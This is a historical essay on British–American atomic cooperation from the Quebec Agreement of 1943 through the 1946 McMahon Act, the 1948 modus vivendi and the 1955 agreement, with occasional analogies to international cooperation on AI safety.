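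The Trail plant was little better as a bargaining tool. The United States was paying about $2.8 million to build and equip it, and Canada could not make the Americans hand over the patents and operating procedures. A British representative urged Canada to seize the plant, but the responsible minister, C. D. Howe, apparently only explored the idea. The American committee had already considered the threat and thought that losing Canadian heavy water would slow the project but not cripple it. It was less sure about losing the ore, but Villa's figures suggest that it had little reason to worry.

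Churchill therefore appealed to Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest aide. Hopkins had told him, apparently at the Casablanca Conference in January 1943, that Roosevelt would put the matter right once the president got home. In *Prime Minister Churchill to the President's Special Assistant (Hopkins)* (1943), a telegram of 16 February, Churchill complained that the US War Department wanted to hear about British experiments while "refusing altogether" to describe its own.

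The Office of the Historian's *List of papers* shows how slow this correspondence was. Hopkins asked for details on 24 February. Churchill sent him a history of the dispute three days later and a reminder on 20 March. In *The President's Special Assistant (Hopkins) to the British Foreign Secretary (Eden)* (1943), dated 15 April, Hopkins promised Anthony Eden a full telegram the following Monday. Eden later wrote that it never arrived.

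### The London talks

Meanwhile, the Americans had found that they still needed some British help. By March 1943 Bush and Conant thought that James Chadwick, who had drafted the MAUD report, and one or two others could contribute enough to justify the risk of showing them how the bomb worked. Kellogg, the company building the diffusion plant, also wanted British comments on its design. These needs were reasons to invite a few experts, but they did not entitle Britain to the rest of the project.

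On 25 May, while Churchill was in Washington, Cherwell met Bush and Hopkins at the White House. He told them Britain wanted the information so that it could make atomic weapons after the war, not to pursue commercial opportunities. This may have eased American suspicion about Britain's commercial motives, but it also confirmed that Britain wanted more than it could use in the current war. Roosevelt promised Churchill a joint project at about the same time. According to an editorial note on Bush's *Hopkins–Bush–Cherwell meeting, 3:30 p.m.* (1943), the President apparently learned what Cherwell had said only on 24 June, when Bush told him. Roosevelt did not tell Bush that day about his promise to Churchill, so Bush kept enforcing the old policy.

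Churchill pressed again on 9 July. Hopkins advised Roosevelt that he had made "a firm commitment" and would have to keep it. On 20 July Roosevelt wrote to Bush, telling him to "renew, in an inclusive manner, the full exchange". Bush had already left for London and did not see the letter for another ten days.

In London Churchill angrily told Bush that American officials were obstructing the President's word of honour. Bush suggested he speak to Stimson, who was also there. On 22 July Stimson and Bush met Churchill, Cherwell and Anderson at 10 Downing Street. None of them knew that Roosevelt had already decided in Britain's favour. Stimson had just been arguing with the British over when to invade France and did not want to disagree with them about everything. Churchill said that Britain had no interest in the commercial uses of atomic energy, and the meeting produced a five-point plan for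 Stimson to take to Roosevelt.

Churchill was able to restore the exchange because Roosevelt valued the alliance and Stimson wanted to protect it. Britain had little to trade and its retaliation had failed, so it relied on a goodwill that rivals could not count on.

### What did the Quebec Agreement require?

Anderson took a draft to Washington in early August and worked through it with Bush and Conant. Roosevelt and Churchill signed the agreement on 19 August 1943, at a Quebec conference mainly about the invasion of France. The text, in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), has a preamble and five articles. The preamble says that the two countries could finish the bomb sooner by pooling their "brains and resources", and that building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste them.

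**No use against each other.** Both countries promised never to use the bomb against the other.

Under this article, neither country could use the bomb against anyone else unless the other agreed. It was the only article that worried Stimson, because Congress would never have accepted it. Britain raised no objection to the bomb's use. *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009) describes how the British representative in Washington warned London on 30 April 1945 that the Americans would soon need an answer. Churchill and Anderson discussed what form their consent should take, and Churchill initialled it on 1 July. The article gave Britain a formal veto, but nobody tested whether the United States would have obeyed a refusal.

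The Quebec Agreement barred each country from telling third parties about the project without the other's consent. This addressed American fears about the Anglo-Soviet agreement as far as official channels were concerned, but it could not stop spies. Soviet military intelligence reportedly learned the terms of the Quebec Agreement within three weeks. Congress first heard of them in 1947.

Because the United States was bearing most of the cost of production, the President would decide Britain's share of any postwar industrial benefits. Churchill disclaimed any interest beyond what the President considered "fair and just". He gave up a possible industry to get the knowledge Britain needed to make its own bomb later. The concession also addressed the American suspicion of Britain's commercial motives, which had done much to cause the breakdown.

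**Rules for sharing information.** The last article set up the Combined Policy Committee and divided the exchange into three levels:

- Members of the committee and their immediate technical advisers would share everything about every part of the project.
- Researchers would have "full and effective interchange" with people in the other country who worked on the same part of it.
- For the design, construction and operation of large plants, the committee would approve arrangements case by case, according to what would finish the bomb soonest.

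The final text's rules on information did not contradict existing American policy. Researchers could still learn only about subjects they were working on, so Britain had no right to results in areas where it did no research. Access to information about plants, where the Americans were furthest ahead, was still decided case by case. Norris argues that this wording was just what Groves needed to withhold information. The British did gain a committee where they could raise complaints and a right to exchange research, including on bomb design, where the Americans had previously refused it.

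### How did the Combined Policy Committee work?

The committee had three American members, Stimson, Bush and Conant. Field Marshal Sir John Dill and J. J. Llewellin represented Britain, and Howe represented Canada, which had not signed the agreement. On 11 August, Churchill had written to the Canadian prime minister that Canada's role in the project justified a seat (Churchill Archives Centre, 1943). The committee was to agree on a programme of work, keep the project under review, allocate scarce materials and equipment, and settle disputes over the agreement. The agreement contained no voting rule, and each government kept control over its own members.

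Exchange resumed slowly. Akers was so confident of an agreement that he had already summoned four leading scientists to North America, and they arrived on the day Roosevelt and Churchill signed it. American scientists would not talk to them because officials had not yet seen the terms. Four days later Bush was still asking Roosevelt for instructions, in a memorandum reproduced in TimeGhost's *America at war! (1941--)*. The four scientists went home. The committee first met on 8 September, and Stimson learned only that morning that he was its chairman. Detailed rules for exchanging information came into force on 14 December, almost four months after the signing.

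The committee met only eight times in the next two years. A technical subcommittee handled more of the routine work and could act on its own when its members were unanimous. The Americans refused to have Akers on it because of his links with Imperial Chemical Industries, so Britain chose Chadwick. This was a lasting improvement because Chadwick had no company behind him and tried to meet every request Groves made for British help. British scientists soon joined the American laboratories, including Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed.

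The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* show that Groves was one of the committee's two secretaries by 1945. At that meeting, the British announced that they would set up an atomic research establishment in Britain. The committee also supervised a joint trust that tried to secure exclusive control of uranium and thorium supplies worldwide. Cooperation was easier on ore than on plant design because both governments wanted the ore and wanted to keep it from other countries.

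Britain remained shut out of important work. Chadwick visited Hanford, the Washington State site where the Americans made plutonium, only once, and almost nobody else from Britain went. Groves agreed to supply heavy water for a reactor the Montreal laboratory wanted to build, but only on strict terms. The laboratory could have data from the American research reactors but not from the production reactors at Hanford, and it could not learn about plutonium chemistry or how to separate plutonium from used fuel. The committee approved this arrangement in September 1944. Wellerstein notes that the British learned much about plutonium anyway through their work at Los Alamos, which suggests that Conant had been right about how hard it was to keep parts of the project separate.

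### The Hyde Park memorandum

The Quebec Agreement did not cover what would happen to the exchange after the war. Roosevelt and Churchill addressed this at Hyde Park in September 1944, in a short private note printed in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), whose title uses the British code name for the project. They promised "full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes after Japan's defeat, unless both governments agreed to end it. They also wrote that the bomb might be used against Japan "after mature consideration". Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist, had urged both men to be open about atomic weapons, in the hope of avoiding an arms race. In the note, they rejected that idea and called for enquiries into his activities.

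This went much further than the Quebec Agreement. A year earlier Churchill had left commercial rights to the President, and now Roosevelt was promising full commercial collaboration. The wording on military collaboration was just as broad. The note did not set levels of exchange, define "full collaboration", or mention the Combined Policy Committee.

Roosevelt did not consult the people who would have to carry out the promise. On 22 September he told Bush that he favoured complete exchange with Britain after the war, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial note*. Cherwell was in the room, which made it awkward for Bush to disagree. Three days later, Bush complained to Stimson that Roosevelt had apparently negotiated with Churchill without any advice from the American group. In Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush wrote that he was "much disturbed". He and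 Stimson's assistant also recalled that Roosevelt had done almost the same thing before the Quebec Agreement.

In 1943 Churchill could remind Roosevelt of his promise, and Roosevelt could order Bush to honour it. This depended on both men staying in office, and even then it took months. According to Brown, Roosevelt never told any member of his government about the 1944 note, and it proved "a dead letter". A similar promise between the American and Chinese leaders would be of little use unless the officials and companies holding the information knew about it and had orders to carry it out.

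When Roosevelt died in April 1945, the American officials responsible for the project had no authenticated copy of the note he had signed, so Stimson had to ask the British government for a photocopy.

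## Why did atomic exchange stop after the war?

When the war ended in 1945, American officials told Britain that it would get no more atomic information until the two governments had made new arrangements, although no law yet required them to withhold it. In November the leaders promised to keep cooperating, but they disagreed about what they had promised. In August 1946 Congress banned sharing most atomic information with any foreign country, and five months later Britain decided to build its own bomb.

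### The promise of November 1945

Clement Attlee, who had replaced Churchill as prime minister in July 1945, went to Washington that November to restart the exchange. On the 15th, he, President Truman and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, issued a public declaration calling for a United Nations commission to propose ways of controlling atomic energy and of exchanging basic science "between all nations" (Truman Library, 1945).

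The next day the three men signed a short private memorandum, whose three points Arneson quotes in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a later summary for the State Department. The men wanted "full and effective cooperation in the field of atomic energy". They agreed that the Combined Policy Committee and the joint uranium trust should continue in a suitable form, and they asked the committee to recommend the arrangements.

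The memorandum's key phrase could be read in two ways. The Quebec Agreement had promised "full and effective interchange" only in scientific research and had put large plants under a stricter rule, so an American official could say that the familiar words still meant research. A British official could reply that the memorandum covered the whole field of atomic energy and made no exception for plants. A promise by Washington and Beijing of "full cooperation on AI safety" would have the same flaw, because one government might mean sharing test results and the other sharing the methods used to train the models.

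There was no time to write a formal agreement during Attlee's visit, so Sir John Anderson, who had come with him, and General Groves drew up a paper of main points. The Combined Policy Committee discussed it on 4 December, and according to the minutes published by the Office of the Historian, the two sides already disagreed about its status. Robert Patterson, the secretary of war, called it a preliminary working paper, while Lord Halifax, the British ambassador, thought it was general guidance for carrying out the leaders' memorandum. The committee asked Groves, the British diplomat Roger Makins and a Canadian to draft an agreement. The draft that came before the committee in early 1946 would have given each country the information it needed for its own atomic programme.

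### The American objections

The American members then asked whether they would have to register the new agreement under Article 102 of the UN Charter, which requires members to register their treaties and international agreements with the UN secretariat, which publishes them. Registration would have revealed that the United States was helping Britain with atomic plants just as it was asking other countries to accept international control.

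Britain suggested recording the terms in the committee's minutes instead of making a new agreement. According to Arneson, the Americans, with Canadian support, replied that this would still change the basis of cooperation set at Quebec, so they would have to report it.

The legal objection was probably weaker than it sounded. In January 1948, when the United States wanted uranium that Britain held, it accepted a new arrangement in the same form, as a minute of the same committee. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, told members of Congress that his legal advisers considered it an informal arrangement that did not need the Senate's approval. He was talking about the Senate rather than the UN, but nobody seems to have treated Article 102 as an obstacle.

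The Americans also objected to where Britain wanted to put its plants. During the talks, Britain announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium for research and for possible industrial or military use. The American members doubted that they should help build such reactors in a country so exposed to attack. Hewlett and Duncan report in *Atomic Shield* that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff made the same case to the State Department in 1947. The chiefs assumed that Britain would be an ally in a future war, but argued that plants there would be closer to the enemy and would tie up uranium ore that American plants could turn into bomb material for all the allies.

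This argument was reasonable for two countries sharing one stock of bombs, but the United States was not offering to share its stock. The British maintained that until the UN controlled atomic energy, they should receive either atomic weapons or the data to start making their own, but the Joint Chiefs' plan would have given them neither.

### Attlee and Truman disagree

The committee reached deadlock on 15 April 1946, and Attlee appealed to Truman the next day. *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an instalment of Truman's memoirs, sets out both sides of the correspondence. Attlee argued that engineering knowledge had accumulated in the United States only because the wartime partners had built the plants there. He said Britain had given up its own work for the common effort, so cooperation could not be "full and effective" unless the Americans shared what they had learned.

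Truman replied on 20 April that the Quebec Agreement had not obliged the United States to help Britain build plants after the war. He called the wording of the new memorandum "very general". He wrote that nobody had told him it was supposed to create such a duty, and that if they had, "I would not have signed the memorandum." According to Arneson's summary, Truman held that the memorandum's wording covered only basic scientific information.

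Truman may well have been surprised, but his officials had less reason to be. In the autumn of 1945, before Attlee's visit, Britain announced its research establishment to the Combined Policy Committee at a meeting chaired by the secretary of war. Halifax added that Britain was also considering large-scale plants, according to the minutes from the Office of the Historian. Either nobody told Truman, or nobody connected the news with the paper he was about to sign.

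Attlee's account of the history was also too favourable to Britain. In a cable of 7 June he wrote that Britain had joined the American effort "in the confident belief" that the results would be freely available, and that this had freed British scientists to work on radar and jet engines. But Britain had passed up a joint project in 1941, and a year later it lacked the means to build plants alone. Attlee's claim did have some support, since the Quebec Agreement described the concentration of production in America as "a wise division of war effort".

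Attlee asked Mackenzie King to back the broad British reading, but King declined. The Canadian embassy instead sent a letter saying that Canada had given the Americans full information during and after the war, and that an American official worked permanently at Canada's atomic site at Chalk River. Acheson (1946), in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*, called the letter a way of avoiding any interpretation. Still, the letter suggests that Canada had acted as though the broad reading were correct.

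Truman did not answer the June cable. He explained in his memoirs that he could not state a policy to Britain until Congress had acted. At the start of February 1947, Makins was still suggesting to the State Department what the reply might contain.

### What the Atomic Energy Act made secret

Congress was working on a bill from Senator Brien McMahon to move the atomic programme from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. According to Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, McMahon's first version had a section titled "Dissemination of Information", which called for the release of technical information "with the utmost liberality" that national policy allowed. By the time the bill became law, a section titled "Control of Information" had replaced it. The Senate passed the bill on 1 June 1946 and the House on 20 July, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, and Truman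 signed it on 1 August.

The new section created a legal category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material such as plutonium, and using that material to generate power. Such data was secret from the moment someone produced it, even if no official had stamped it secret, and it stayed secret until the Commission decided it was safe to publish. Passing it on could carry the death penalty. According to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, this law and the 1954 law that replaced it are the only American statutes to set up a programme for restricting information.

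The US Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) barred the exchange of industrial information with foreign governments as well. Its stated purposes included sharing this information "on a reciprocal basis" once the world had effective safeguards against military use, but no exchange with any country could begin until Congress declared by joint resolution that such safeguards existed. The Act made no exception for Britain or Canada, and the president could not grant one. The Soviet Union could therefore prolong Britain's exclusion by refusing to agree to safeguards.

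Other parts of the Act barred practical help. Nobody could export fissionable material, or engage "directly or indirectly" in producing it outside the United States. That seems to have prevented an American company from helping with a British plutonium reactor, even if it told the British nothing new.

Makins found out how strict the Act was when he called on the new Commission on 29 January 1947. Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, read parts of it aloud to him, and all five told him that it forbade them to continue the wartime partnership, whatever Britain thought the earlier promises meant. A few days later Makins visited Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, who recorded their talk in *Memorandum of Conversation*.

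Makins said Britain would ideally like each country to send people to see everything the other was doing, but admitted that the Act made this impossible. He instead offered a list of twelve or fourteen technical problems that the Americans had already solved. None would stop the British or Canadian programmes, but each might delay particular work by six months or more. He also suggested that the Act might not apply to discoveries made before it passed, but Acheson saw "no possible legal basis" for that.

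Secrecy rules also restricted research that was not secret. Makins complained that British scientists could not join unclassified work on cyclotrons, a type of particle accelerator, at the University of California because others there were doing classified work. A similar rule today could keep a foreign researcher out of harmless safety work at an AI company because the company also trains frontier models in the same building.

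### What did Congress know about the wartime promises?

Almost nobody in Congress knew that Roosevelt had made any promises. Officials who had a copy of the Quebec Agreement did not show it to members before they voted on the Act. In February 1947, six months after the Act became law, Acheson was still telling the Combined Policy Committee what would happen "if it became necessary" to inform Congress.

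Hewlett and Duncan describe how officials briefed members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy twice that May. On 5 May the members learned that half the uranium ore from the Belgian Congo was going to Britain, and Senator Tom Connally was astonished to discover that the British knew how to make a bomb. A week later Acheson told them that neither country could use the bomb without the other's consent. Senators Bourke Hickenlooper and Arthur Vandenberg were outraged, and by August Hickenlooper was calling the arrangement "intolerable".

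Churchill had been just as secretive at home. In a debate printed in Hansard (1954), the record of the British Parliament, he said the agreement had been too secret to show to Parliament, so neither country had ratified it. Attlee, who had served in Churchill's War Cabinet, recalled that its members had learned of the agreement but not its contents. Churchill said an official had struck the code name "Tube Alloys" from his telegram to them.

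It is doubtful that keeping the wartime agreement secret from the senators cost Britain the exchange. People often cite as proof McMahon's remark to Churchill in 1952, quoted in *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, that if the senators had seen the agreement, "there would have been no McMahon Act". But McMahon was speaking six years later to the man who had signed the agreement, and he had good reason to be polite. When his colleagues found out about the agreement in 1947, they wanted to cancel it, and nobody proposed an exception for Britain. If they had known in 1946, they might have treated Britain better, or they might have been just as angry.

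### How much did the Nunn May case matter?

In September 1945 a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa defected with evidence of a large spy network in Canada. One of its members was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked at the wartime reactor laboratory in Montreal and had given the Soviet Union information and uranium samples. The news became public in February 1946, while Congress was considering McMahon's bill. In May a London court sentenced Nunn May to ten years in prison.

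Brown argues that the case helped those in Congress who wanted tighter secrecy and opposed any international exchange. He links the case to the change from "Dissemination" to "Control". The timing fits, and the case hurt Britain in particular because the spy was British and had gained his access through the wartime partnership. But many in Congress already wanted to protect what they saw as an American secret, so the case probably made the law harsher without being the main reason for it.

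The Nunn May spy case also cannot explain why the exchange stopped. Information stopped flowing when the war ended, months before the public heard of the case. Truman, Attlee and King already knew about the spy network when they promised full cooperation in November. Truman did not mention spies in the parts of his April telegram that he later printed.

Americans who feared leaks through Britain were more right than they knew. Donald Maclean, a British embassy diplomat who was also a Soviet agent, signed the minutes of the February 1947 meeting where Acheson explained the Act to the British. Maclean fled to Moscow in 1951.

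### Which explanation fits the documents best?

The end of the war clearly helped stop the exchange. The Quebec rule on plants was meant to speed up work on the bomb, and by August 1945 the Americans had built one. The defeat of Germany and Japan also removed the strongest argument for making sacrifices to help an ally. Yet the two countries kept buying uranium together without a common enemy, so peace alone did not make cooperation impossible.

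Truman said he was protecting the UN negotiations. He may have meant it, since he said so in private and a secret deal on atomic plants would have looked inconsistent with the new declaration. Attlee saw no conflict between such a deal and the negotiations. According to the *Minutes of Meeting of Prime Ministers*, published by Australia's foreign ministry, he told Commonwealth leaders in 1946 that he was sceptical of control through international inspectors. He did not want Britain to wait for a system that might never come.

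The Americans also applied this principle selectively. At the December 1945 meeting, the Combined Policy Committee reaffirmed its policy of seeking exclusive control of uranium and thorium. This policy was just as secret as sharing reactor designs and at least as hard to reconcile with international control. Patterson supported keeping the policy until a wider arrangement was possible. Attlee wanted to pool information too, and asked Truman why the two governments should stop doing so while they continued to pool raw materials.

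The documents best support the explanation that atomic exchange stopped because it mostly helped Britain. The United States kept up the part that brought it ore. The British had a stake in the matter when they complained of this imbalance, but American records also support it. When Lovett presented the 1948 arrangement to Congress, he recommended its terms on information by saying, "We stand to learn more than we give." The same imbalance was also behind the restrictions of 1942, but after the war no president overruled his officials for the sake of the alliance.

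Roitto (2015) goes further and suggests that the Americans seem to have used "atomic diplomacy" against Britain to strengthen their own postwar position. The documents from 1946 are clearer evidence of American reluctance to give something away than of a plan to weaken Britain.

The November memorandum did not say whether it covered plants, which made it easy for Truman to refuse help with them. If it had, he would have had to honour it or refuse to sign it, and Britain would at least have known whether to expect that help. The earlier promises were secret, so no member of Congress could defend them while the bill was going through. Once the Act passed, Truman could no longer reverse his refusal, because only Congress could lift the ban.

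### Britain decides to build its own bomb

British officials had begun contingency plans for making plutonium in September 1945, two months before the Washington memorandum. In January 1947, a small group of ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb. Brown notes that the main economic ministers were not at the meeting, although the country was close to bankruptcy. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, won the argument by saying that Britain "could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly".

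Britain's early planning suggests that it would have wanted its own bomb even without the McMahon Act, although writers sometimes say the Act drove it to build one. The Act certainly strengthened Bevin's case. With American help, Britain would probably have had a bomb sooner. Makins told Acheson that the missing information would save Britain time, money and effort but was not indispensable. British scientists already knew a great deal from their work at Los Alamos, and they tested their first bomb less than six years after Britain decided to build it.

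## How was atomic exchange rebuilt between 1947 and 1958?

Atomic exchange resumed because the United States needed uranium that Britain was storing. In January 1948 Britain let the Americans have the ore in return for permission to discuss a short list of subjects with American scientists. Exchange on weapon design resumed only ten years later, after Britain had built its own atomic and hydrogen bombs.

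### The uranium bargain

In July 1946 the two governments agreed to split all new uranium ore equally for the time being. Arneson explains that Britain then accumulated far more ore than it needed, while the American programme ran short. By late 1947 Britain held about 3,200 tons and had no large reactor to put it in. American plants needed 2,547 tons a year, so the British stock could have supplied them for about fifteen months.

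Some members of Congress wanted to make uranium a condition of the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme to rebuild Europe. Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, opposed this, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947). He argued that no British government could give up such an important asset for a sum that would barely affect its financial crisis. South Africa, a promising source of ore, was outside the aid programme and already had gold and dollars.

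Lovett's department decided not to openly offer information in exchange for ore, but everyone at the meeting could see that the two were linked. His assistant, Edmund Gullion, complained that the Atomic Energy Commission's draft proposals gave the British little reason to keep talking, let alone give up their stockpile. Lovett warned that American negotiators should not mention an exchange of information unless they meant to carry it out, because some people already thought the United States had stalled more than once.

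The 1946 Act left the negotiators little room. David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, refused to give them a "blank check". Herbert Marks, its lawyer, doubted that they could rely on the clause about basic scientific information, which Congress had written mainly to govern declassification. James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, pointed to the Act's aim of promoting national security and said he would defend any exchange that served it. The government adopted much the same test. Lovett told Congress that each exchange would depend on how far it promoted American security.

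At a conference on declassification that November, the Commission's staff had also informally asked British and Canadian scientists what they wanted to know. The requests were moderate, and the Commission's general manager thought he could justify most of them as serving the American interest.

When the Combined Policy Committee met on 10 December 1947, Vannevar Bush asked for examples of what the three countries might share. Lilienthal named radiological safety procedures first and chemical extraction second, according to the minutes of the meeting from the Office of the Historian. Safety was an easy place to start because knowing how to protect workers from radiation helps a country run a plutonium plant but doesn't tell it how to build the plant or the bomb. Chemical extraction was more sensitive, since it could include separating plutonium from used fuel.

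The British negotiators had arrived with orders not to ship any uranium. The Americans showed them the production figures and argued that no Western country would be secure if American bomb production slowed. Halfway through the talks the British went home to consult ministers and came back ready to agree.

### What did the *modus vivendi* change?

On 7 January 1948 the American, British and Canadian representatives each declared that his government intended to proceed on the basis of a paper called the *modus vivendi*. The text (U.S. Department of State, *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1948*, 1976) cancelled almost every earlier atomic agreement among the three countries, including the Quebec Agreement, the Hyde Park note and the private memorandum of November 1945. It kept the Combined Policy Committee, the joint uranium trust, the public declaration of 1945, and some arrangements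 on patents and Brazilian ore.

The United States received all the ore from the Belgian Congo for 1948 and 1949. If that was not enough, it could draw on the British stockpile. Every quarter, officials compared the American reserve with an agreed minimum, which at first equalled a year's needs. They set aside enough British ore to cover any shortfall and normally shipped it at the end of the year. If the American reserve fell below seven months' supply, Britain had to send an emergency shipment. Britain kept 600 tons to fill two reactors, 770 tons for material moving through its plants and a reserve of 660 tons.

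The Americans also no longer needed British consent to use the bomb. Senator Vandenberg, who had been outraged by the consent requirement the previous May, congratulated the State Department on getting more than he had thought possible. Britain, in turn, was no longer bound by the Quebec clause that let the President decide Britain's share of any atomic industry.

In return for the ore, Britain could exchange information in nine areas:

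1. subjects that officials had already proposed to declassify immediately
2. health and safety, including experiments to establish safe levels of radiation
3. radioisotopes, the radioactive forms of elements, and their use in research
4. the basic nuclear and other physical properties of the elements
5. the detection of a distant nuclear explosion
6. the basic properties of materials used in reactors
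7. extraction chemistry
8. the design of natural uranium reactors "in which the power generated is not wasted"
9. general research experience with certain low-power reactors

This was a positive list, which permits only the subjects named, and weapons were not on it. Lilienthal told the committee that even the listed areas were broad, so officials would have to check individual topics within them against each country's laws. He would not give the American scientific adviser full discretion to approve topics.

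Britain also got approval to share a shorter list of topics, including health and safety and methods of finding uranium, with other Commonwealth countries. A recipient had to meet a test of "current usability", which closely resembled Conant's rule of 1942. New Zealand could have the design of a small British research reactor partly because New Zealand scientists were about to go home and would know the design anyway.

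Lovett may have exaggerated when he assured sceptical members of Congress that the terms on information favoured the United States, but the wider bargain did. The rules on ore set tonnages, dates and a trigger for emergency shipments, while the rules on information had no such specifics, so a cautious official could satisfy them by sharing very little. Britain had some leverage because it could ask for a review of the ore allocations if relations changed substantially, but it had no right to any particular information.

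### How well did the list work?

The exchange began well in May and June 1948, when three American reactor specialists visited Britain under the eighth area, and Lilienthal was pleased with how much the British told them. But by July the American defence establishment had still not started work on the fifth area, which covered detecting explosions, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1948). The delay seems to have come from slow administration rather than a dispute about secrecy.

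The visitors also reported that Britain was preparing to produce plutonium, apparently for weapons. The Commission asked whether this should affect future cooperation. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Minutes of the Meeting of the American Members* (1948), Lovett replied that the Americans had never assumed Britain would refrain from making weapons, and that the British had told his department about their weapons research in March. He and his colleagues decided to continue the exchange but propose no new areas. If Britain formally requested more, they would talk to Congress and then seriously consider the request.

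In August, Lilienthal told the public that the three countries were sharing technical information in limited areas. The Commission told the Associated Press that weapons were not included, according to the Northern Advocate's *Britain, Canada, U.S. Share Atomic Secrets* (1948).

A dispute that summer showed how hard it was to separate reactor knowledge from weapons knowledge. Cyril Smith, a metallurgist who advised the Commission, was about to visit Britain with permission to discuss the basic metallurgy of plutonium. Officials had treated this topic as part of the sixth area because plutonium can be a reactor material. But plutonium is also used in the core of a bomb, and knowing how to shape it helps a weapon designer. Commissioner Lewis Strauss and senior members of Congress objected, and the Commission told Smith not to discuss the topic. Hewlett and Duncan treat the affair as part of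 a wider breakdown in cooperation.

A general heading such as "reactor materials" had let two honest officials reach opposite conclusions about the same topic. An AI agreement that listed "model evaluation" could cause the same kind of disagreement, because a method for testing whether a model can break into computers may also help someone train it to do so.

Health and safety caused much less trouble, because all three countries had workers to protect and a shared limit on radiation exposure gave none of them a better weapon. In September 1949 their scientists met at Chalk River in Canada to compare the limits they used.

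Detecting explosions soon mattered too. That same month the United States analysed radioactive traces from the first Soviet atomic test and secretly consulted Britain before Truman announced the discovery on 23 September, according to the National Security Archive. The historian Michael Goodman traces every later development in Anglo-American atomic intelligence back to the *modus vivendi*. Both countries wanted to know what the Soviet Union was doing, and each could collect evidence the other lacked.

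Arneson found that the United States shared less than Britain wanted, mainly because of the 1946 Act, while consistently receiving most of the available ore. Some American officials thought limiting the exchange was short-sighted. An American paper, *Some Considerations in Support of the Technical Cooperation Program*, argued that the ore supply suffered whenever the United States cut back the exchange. Belgium, which controlled the Congo mines, was among the countries turning to Britain, France and the Netherlands for the help with reactors that the Americans would not give them.

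### The negative list for other military secrets

Outside atomic energy, the two governments used almost the opposite rule. In January 1950 their representatives approved a policy on classified military information, printed in the U.S. Department of State's *Documents Relating to the Exchange of Classified Military Information*. They agreed on a "full and frank interchange" of everything except a limited number of fields they had already declared closed. This was a negative list, like the rule British ministers had adopted during the war.

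| | Atomic energy, 1948 | Other military information, 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject that nobody has listed | Stays secret | Open to exchange |
| Changing the list | The committee must agree to add an area | Either government may close a newly developed field by giving notice |
| Main further limits | National laws and a check on each topic | No release to other countries without consent, and no use for non-military production |

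The difference matters most for new inventions, which nobody has listed yet. The atomic rule kept a discovery secret until officials in three countries agreed to open the subject, while the military rule let scientists discuss it until one government objected. The military rule is much better for fast-moving research, but it requires each side to trust the other with discoveries that neither has foreseen.

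The military policy immediately restarted exchange on guided missiles. Its supporting security agreement, which the chiefs of staff had approved in 1948, also protected the sender's patent rights and barred the recipient from using the information for commercial production. The governments therefore addressed the commercial suspicions of 1942 with a specific rule instead of withholding the information.

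A joint board also controlled the release of secrets that the two countries had developed together. It had to agree unanimously before either country could release them to anyone else, unless the two had placed the project in a less sensitive category. The British asked that the board work quickly and consider more than security, presumably because they expected it to be slow and to consider only security.

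### The failed partnership of 1949 and 1950

The ore allocations of 1948 covered only two years, so the governments needed a new arrangement by the end of 1949. American officials wanted to use the negotiations to combine the three countries' programmes more closely. Talks began in Washington on 20 September, three days before Truman announced the Soviet test.

By 30 September the delegations had agreed on how much uranium they could expect each year until 1955. The supply would be enough for a larger American programme, the Canadian programme, and Britain's two plutonium reactors and small diffusion plant, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1949). The Americans could therefore no longer argue that a British bomb would use up ore they needed. The British said they could build and test a weapon with their own resources.

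In December, the Wanganui Chronicle's *Partnership In Atomic Weapons* (1949) described a draft deal, citing diplomatic sources. The three countries would share research secrets, but only the United States would make bombs. The report wrongly said that Britain had never used its right to half of the Congo ore. Britain had received half of the new ore under the 1946 arrangement. But the report was right that ore was one of the American motives.

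The US Defense Department supported a version in which Britain would send its plutonium to the United States for the Americans to make into weapons. This would have used the three countries' resources efficiently and addressed the Joint Chiefs' worry about plants close to the Soviet Union. But British ministers, who had refused to accept an American monopoly, would have had to hand over their plutonium and rely on an American promise to return some of it as bombs.

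British police arrested Klaus Fuchs on 2 February 1950, and the talks collapsed. Any fuller partnership would have needed help from Congress, which was now even less willing to trust Britain with atomic secrets.

The talks were still making progress a week after Truman announced the Soviet test, so the test had not ended them. Fuchs's arrest was the immediate cause of their failure, but the three governments had not yet settled who would make and control the bombs, so the talks might have failed anyway. Atomic intelligence cooperation continued with little disruption after the arrest. The Americans seem to have been most willing to overlook the risk of British leaks where they needed British help.

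### Britain catches up, then falls behind again

Britain exploded its first atomic bomb off the coast of Western Australia on 3 October 1952. British leaders wanted a weapon of their own, but they also hoped their tests would persuade the Americans to cooperate. The timing was unlucky, because less than a month later the United States tested its first thermonuclear device, which used an atomic explosion to make light atoms fuse and released hundreds of times as much energy as the British bomb.

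American policy was nevertheless becoming more generous. A paper in the U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National Security Affairs* gave several reasons to tell allies more about atomic weapons. Allies could then plan their own defence and protect their civilians better. They might also be readier to act with the United States in a crisis, which would leave it freer to use its atomic weapons. The paper also mentioned uranium ore, but this was now only one of the reasons.

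The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed the US government to tell allies an atomic weapon's size, weight, shape, explosive power and effects, and how to deliver it, but not how to design or make one. An allied air force could use this information to adapt its bombers and plan for war. The United States and Britain signed an agreement under the law in June 1955.

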